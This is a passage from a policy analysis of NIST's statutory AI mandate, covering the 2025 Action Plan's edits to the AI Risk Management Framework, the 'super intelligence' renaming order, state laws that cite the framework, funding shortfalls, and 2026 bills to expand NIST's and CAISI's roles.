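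A week later, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a program Trump had created by executive order to speed up scientific research with AI. NIST is contributing two projects through its AI centers for manufacturing and critical infrastructure. This work has less to do with trustworthiness than any of NIST's other AI work in 2026.

NIST credited the Action Plan for its November 2, 2026, report on managing AI incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the report as "motivated by federal directive" and links those words to the plan. The report draws on a May workshop with more than 400 participants and covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and may write new material for companies that develop models. Participants wanted to know who is responsible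 when one company builds a model, another deploys it and a third uses it. Section 22A does not mention incidents, but the framework it requires must include ways of mitigating risks from AI, and a plan for handling accidents is one of them.

A week later NIST released a draft on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems. This edition focuses on agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life when they happen. For example, an attacker can corrupt training data before the system is in use. NIST will accept comments until December 18.

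NIST's announcement of the draft cites neither an executive order nor a statute. But section 22A lists resistance to adversarial attacks as a research topic, and NIST published earlier editions in January 2024 and March 2025, under two presidents with very different AI policies. The draft is probably the best example of work that NIST would have done without any executive order.

### Removing three subjects from the framework

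In the Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". A White House plan cannot change what Congress requires of the framework, so NIST can follow this instruction only where section 22A(c) allows it.

The aspects of trustworthiness that NIST must define under (c)(2) include fairness, bias and ethics, but not misinformation, climate change, or diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST can therefore delete a good deal:

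- Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks, mostly concerns who works on a system. NIST can remove that wording.
- Measure 2.12 asks organizations to assess the environmental impact of training and running AI models. No part of (c)(2) requires it.
- The executive summary of version 1.0, which NIST reproduces online, refers to risks to "the environment, and the planet". NIST can remove this too.

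NIST cannot drop its definitions of fairness and bias, because Congress requires them. Its description of fairness in version 1.0 refers to "equality and equity", so removing the word "equity" would mean changing a required definition. NIST could rewrite the sentence without the word, as long as the new version still explained fairness.

Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, should stay as well, because paragraph (c)(1) requires methods for assessing trustworthiness. The employer in the earlier example was testing a product for bias, which differs from running a diversity program for staff, even if both involve counting men and women.

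There is a reasonable case for some of the deletions, because (c)(2) is about properties of AI systems and the makeup of a company's workforce is not one. The case for removing references to misinformation is much weaker, because false content is among the most obvious risks of generative AI and (c)(1) refers to mitigating "risks from" AI systems without excluding any. NIST could probably omit them and still comply, because Congress did not list the risks it had in mind, but the framework would be less useful to a company that runs a chatbot.

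Most of NIST's material on misinformation is in the Generative AI Profile, under information integrity. The instruction names only the AI RMF, and NIST's notice of a revision refers only to version 1.0. NIST has not made clear whether it will edit the profile too.

NIST appears not to have published a revised text by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the Action Plan. Its website lists a revised version as "in progress". NIST has some discretion to use a shorter process than it did for version 1.0, because the Act requires public comment only "as appropriate".

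### "Super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and "AI" with "SI". Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), applies to official letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms in any applicable setting, according to the extract in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

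Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human at almost everything. The order uses the term much more broadly, so the employer's résumé tool counts as super intelligence. The lawyer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the 2020 Act's definition of AI and so covers the same systems.

NIST adopted the new term quickly. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), quotes a notice in which the agency said it was "working to update its communications". By September 30 NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. The abstract of the November draft on adversarial machine learning refers to "SI systems", but the keywords in its catalog entry (Hamin, *Adversarial Machine Learning*,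 2026) still include "artificial intelligence".

NIST now writes about "SI", but Section 22A still directs it to work on artificial intelligence. Only Congress can amend the section, and the order does not purport to do so. The order also does not change existing regulations, contracts or older documents. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose legislation defining super intelligence. Wiley expects that any such proposal could affect the 2020 Act and the provisions on NIST's standards work. If Congress changed the definition as well as the name, the scope of NIST's mandate could also change.

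### How state laws give the framework legal weight

State legislatures have given NIST's voluntary documents some of the legal force that Congress withheld. Since January 2026, California has required developers of advanced AI to publish their approach to "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" (section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum). The provision doesn't name NIST, but the AI RMF is an obvious candidate for a developer to discuss. Developers can decide against using the framework as long as they publish their approach. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty.

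The legal defense in Texas depends more directly on NIST. The Texas act names the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile. A company that substantially complies with the profile, or with another recognized framework, can use the defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review. NIST can therefore change what counts as compliance in Texas by revising the profile. If NIST removed the pages on information integrity, a company could qualify for the defense with no plan for dealing with misinformation. The rescission of Biden's order, which prompted the profile, had little effect on documents NIST had already finished, and Texas companies can still rely on the profile in court.

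Montana's narrower law requires anyone who deploys AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. Deployers there could use NIST's planned critical infrastructure profile to help meet that requirement. Colorado's 2024 act initially went furthest, requiring companies that deploy certain AI systems to align their risk management with the AI RMF or a comparable framework and offering them a defense for doing so. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards.

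Other legislatures have considered going further than Texas. A bill in Washington State would presume that a company had obeyed the law if it followed the AI RMF. This would be generous to companies, because NIST lets each organization set its own limits on risk.

Courts may also use the framework where no AI statute applies. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that courts already use documents like the AI RMF to decide whether a company took reasonable care. The two decisions it cites date from 2000 and 2012, before the framework existed, so they show only that judges accept industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence. Following a standard does not always protect a company. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler*, a 2008 Tennessee case, the carmaker was liable for punitive damages despite complying with industry standards, because it knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn its customers.

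## What Congress authorized, what it paid, and the bills to renew the mandate

Congress authorized $390.72 million for section 22A over five years but appropriated far less. In fiscal years 2021 and 2022, NIST's AI funding was less than half of the authorized sum. The authorization of funds expired on September 30, 2025, but NIST's duties continue and Congress still funds AI work at the agency. Several members want to expand the mandate or increase its funding.

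### Authorized sums and actual money

Subsection (h) authorizes $64 million for fiscal year 2021, $70.4 million for 2022, $77.44 million for 2023, $85.18 million for 2024 and $93.7 million for 2025, according to the U.S. Code. Each amount is about 10 percent larger than the one before. The 2021 authorization came too late to affect that year's budget, because the spending law for 2021 took effect five days before section 5301 did.

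| Fiscal year | Authorized for section 22A | Requested for AI at NIST | Provided for AI at NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $64 million | — | About $31 million |
| 2022 | $70.4 million | $15 million increase | At least $31 million |
| 2023 | $77.44 million | $15 million increase | — |
| 2024 | $85.18 million | — | Up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute; no confirmed total |
| 2025 | $93.7 million | — | No separate figure |
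| 2026 | None | — | At least $55 million; up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2027 | None | — | Undecided |

A dash marks an entry with no confirmed AI figure. There is none for 2025 because Congress extended the previous year's funding for the whole year and published no explanatory statement, the document in which it usually tells agencies how to divide their money.

The columns are only roughly comparable. The authorized sums are for section 22A alone, the amounts provided are for NIST's AI work in general, and the requests are for increases on top of existing funding. NIST may spend more than an "at least" amount and less than an "up to" amount.

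Part of the shortfall arose because the White House asked for less than Congress had authorized. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2022 Budget Submission to Congress*, the Biden administration requested $15 million more for trustworthy AI, with 16 new positions. That would have raised funding from about $31 million to about $46 million, roughly two-thirds of the authorized amount. *NIST Budget* (Ambrose 2022) reports that Congress instead told NIST to spend at least $31 million on AI, about the same as the year before. For 2023, the administration asked for another $15 million increase, partly to build testbeds for regular evaluations of AI systems. It also requested $8 million to prepare for international negotiations on standards for AI and other new technologies.

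NIST's total budget is a poor guide to what it can spend on AI, because Congress also uses the agency's accounts to pay for local projects. Ambrose reports that NIST's funding rose by nearly 20 percent in 2022, but by only 3 percent without these projects. The largest project, $60 million for research facilities at the University of South Alabama's medical college, received nearly twice the minimum for all of NIST's AI work.

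Funding for AI at NIST improved in 2026, the first year without an authorized sum. The Trump administration had proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by $325 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Congress rejected the cut and provided $1.847 billion for the agency, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. President Trump signed the spending law on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The law's explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, calls for at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science. It also provides up to $10 million to expand AI work through CAISI, the same maximum Congress set for the AI Safety Institute in 2024.

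The $55 million is well above the 2022 minimum, and AI's share of NIST's research budget has also grown. Excluding local projects, the share was at least 3.8 percent in 2022 and at least 6.5 percent in 2026. But if Congress had continued the 10 percent annual increases, the authorized amount for 2026 would have been about $103 million, nearly twice the guaranteed minimum of $55 million.

The same gap has appeared in other NIST funding. *The National Institute of Standards and Technology* (Sargent 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes an earlier plan to double funding for NIST's laboratories and construction and for two other science agencies. Congress authorized the increases in 2007 and 2010 but then provided less than it had authorized. Funding for the NIST accounts grew by 42.3 percent in the decade to 2016, well short of doubling. Congress can authorize a large sum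 without spending any money, but an appropriation has to compete with everything else in the same spending bill.

### The 2027 spending bill

Congress had not settled NIST's funding for fiscal year 2027 by early December 2026. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

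The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), by 32 votes to 28 on May 13 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill provides $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programs, not counting local projects. That is $119 million, or about 14 percent, less than in 2026 and $4 million less than the White House requested, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

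The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft only on November 12, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, compared with around $1 billion in the House bill. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists AI among the fields this money supports but gives no separate amount for AI or CAISI. Congress could cut NIST's research budget without reducing its AI work by again setting a minimum for AI, but the agency's other laboratories would then have to absorb more of the cut.

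### Duties without an authorized sum

NIST must still update the AI RMF periodically and take part in developing standards, even though the years for which Congress authorized funding have ended. Subsection (h) concerns only money, and nothing else in section 22A depends on it. Congress can also fund work that has no current authorization, as it did in 2026.

Congress can also stop funding a program it created. In 2007 it established the Technology Innovation Program, through which NIST supported new technology at smaller companies. It provided no money for the program after 2011, according to Sargent. NIST's AI work therefore depends more on yearly appropriations than on whether subsection (h) is up to date.

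NIST as a whole has a separate authorization that runs through 2027. Sargent notes that the CHIPS and Science Act allowed the agency's funding to grow from $1.230 billion in 2022 to $2.283 billion. Both 2027 bills would provide less than half of the larger amount.

A renewed authorization would still be useful to NIST. The agency's supporters could cite the authorized amount in budget negotiations, and Congress could use the same bill to revise its duties.

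### H.R. 8516 and guidance on risk tolerances

California Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), on April 27. The House referred it to the Science Committee and six others.

Section 121 of the bill would amend section 22A directly. The NIST Director would have to develop voluntary guidance on building, releasing and assessing AI systems, and update it periodically. The guidance would have two main parts:

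- methods for setting "reasonable risk tolerances" for different uses of AI, based on the risks of both intended and unintended uses;
- practices for documenting and disclosing how a system works, including its training data, capabilities, limitations, test results and security measures.

The part on risk tolerances partly addresses the complaint that the AI RMF contains no pass marks. The employer with the résumé tool chose its 80 percent limit itself. The bill would require NIST to explain how an employer might arrive at such a number, but not to say whether 80 percent is high enough, though it would not stop NIST from suggesting a figure.

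The documentation part goes further than the dataset practices Congress ordered in 2021 by also covering the model and the use of intellectual property and personal information in training. NIST would have to recommend how to use each practice on its list. Within 18 months of enactment, the Director would have to brief the two congressional committees that oversee NIST on what the agency had produced. Section 22A does not currently require such a briefing.

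However, H.R. 8516 would authorize no new money for section 22A. It would move the existing authorizations, which end in 2025, from subsection (h) to subsection (i) without changing them. The new duty would apply only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NIST could delay the guidance if Congress did not fund it.

The bill does authorize $5 million over five years for a pilot program to bring more standards meetings to the United States. NIST would pay up to half the cost of hosting each one. Domestic meetings would support NIST's duty to take part in standards work because American companies and agencies could attend them more easily.

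### Putting CAISI into law

H.R. 8516 would also establish CAISI, NIST's center for testing advanced AI models, in law. The center now exists by decision of the commerce secretary. The bill would authorize $10 million for fiscal year 2027 and close the center after six years unless Congress renewed it. The Director would have to report to Congress each year on CAISI's budget, its goals and how its work is measured.

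The House Science Committee unanimously approved a separate CAISI bill by Obernolte on June 25, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032 and rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The next step was a vote by the full House.

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many critical technical experts the center could hire. Committee chairman Brian Babin also supported a higher amount but did not want the dispute to endanger the bill.

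The $100 million would have been more than Congress authorized for all of section 22A in any year. Obernolte's proposal shows that some members' priorities have shifted toward testing advanced models, which section 22A permits but does not require.

Roll Call reports that the committee approved several smaller bills for NIST at the same meeting. One would require voluntary guidelines for making federal data easier to use in training AI, a subject close to the data-sharing guidance due in January 2022. Another would require a pilot program on documenting AI models, a practice that section 22A lists only as a possible research topic. A third would have NIST set up a voluntary program to track vulnerabilities in AI systems.

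### Making federal agencies use the framework

In January 2024 Lieu and several colleagues also introduced a bill to make the AI RMF mandatory for federal agencies. Under the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, the White House budget office would have directed agencies to use the framework. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

It would have required agencies, but not private companies, to follow the framework. Companies that sell AI to the government would probably still have been affected, because an agency cannot document a product's risks without information from its maker.

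None of these bills would let NIST regulate companies. By contrast, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

### More money, more power, or neither

The case for more money is fairly strong. Congress has expanded NIST's AI work faster than its funding, and CAISI's maximum funding in 2026 was the same as its predecessor's in 2024, although models had become much more capable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that developing standards for evaluating AI risks requires federal support, and it organized a coalition letter asking for larger NIST appropriations. The stability of the funding also matters. The Stand Up for Science Foundation warns that, without firmer protections in the spending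 bills, the administration could delay or redirect money meant for science agencies.

Obernolte gave the best reason for caution, which is that nobody has worked out what CAISI needs. That depends on how many models it must test, how thoroughly and how often. The administration's reasons for cutting NIST had less to do with AI. According to MeriTalk, the administration complained in its 2026 budget request that NIST had funded teaching materials promoting a "radical climate agenda".

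Even with ten times its present budget, CAISI would need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model, and the developer could release the model whatever the tests found. This lack of authority is what those who want binding rules care about most. A company under pressure from competitors has an obvious reason to refuse a test that might delay a product.

Those who want NIST to stay non-regulatory worry that companies would stop cooperating if it became a regulator. NIST also works in standards bodies that operate by consensus, where other members might trust it less if it could later enforce the standards. In line with this reasoning, the CAISI section of H.R. 8516 rules out any new enforcement power for the Director and any requirement for companies to share data. For companies that do share information with the center, it also revives the 2014 protection against regulatory use,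 which section 22A lacks.

H.R. 8516 would prevent a regulator from acting against a developer on the basis of anything the developer had shared, but the text does not make clear whether CAISI's own test results would count as shared information. Suppose a developer gives CAISI early access to a model, and the center finds that the model can break into a power company's network. If the test results counted, a regulator could not use them against the developer, even though they might be the government's best evidence of a serious danger.

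Congress could avoid some of this conflict by having NIST develop the tests and a regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department decide which results were unacceptable. The regulator would have its own power to demand information. Companies might still be wary of NIST if the two offices worked closely together. But NIST would keep the role it has had since 1901, and the company selling a product would not be the one to decide how much risk was acceptable.
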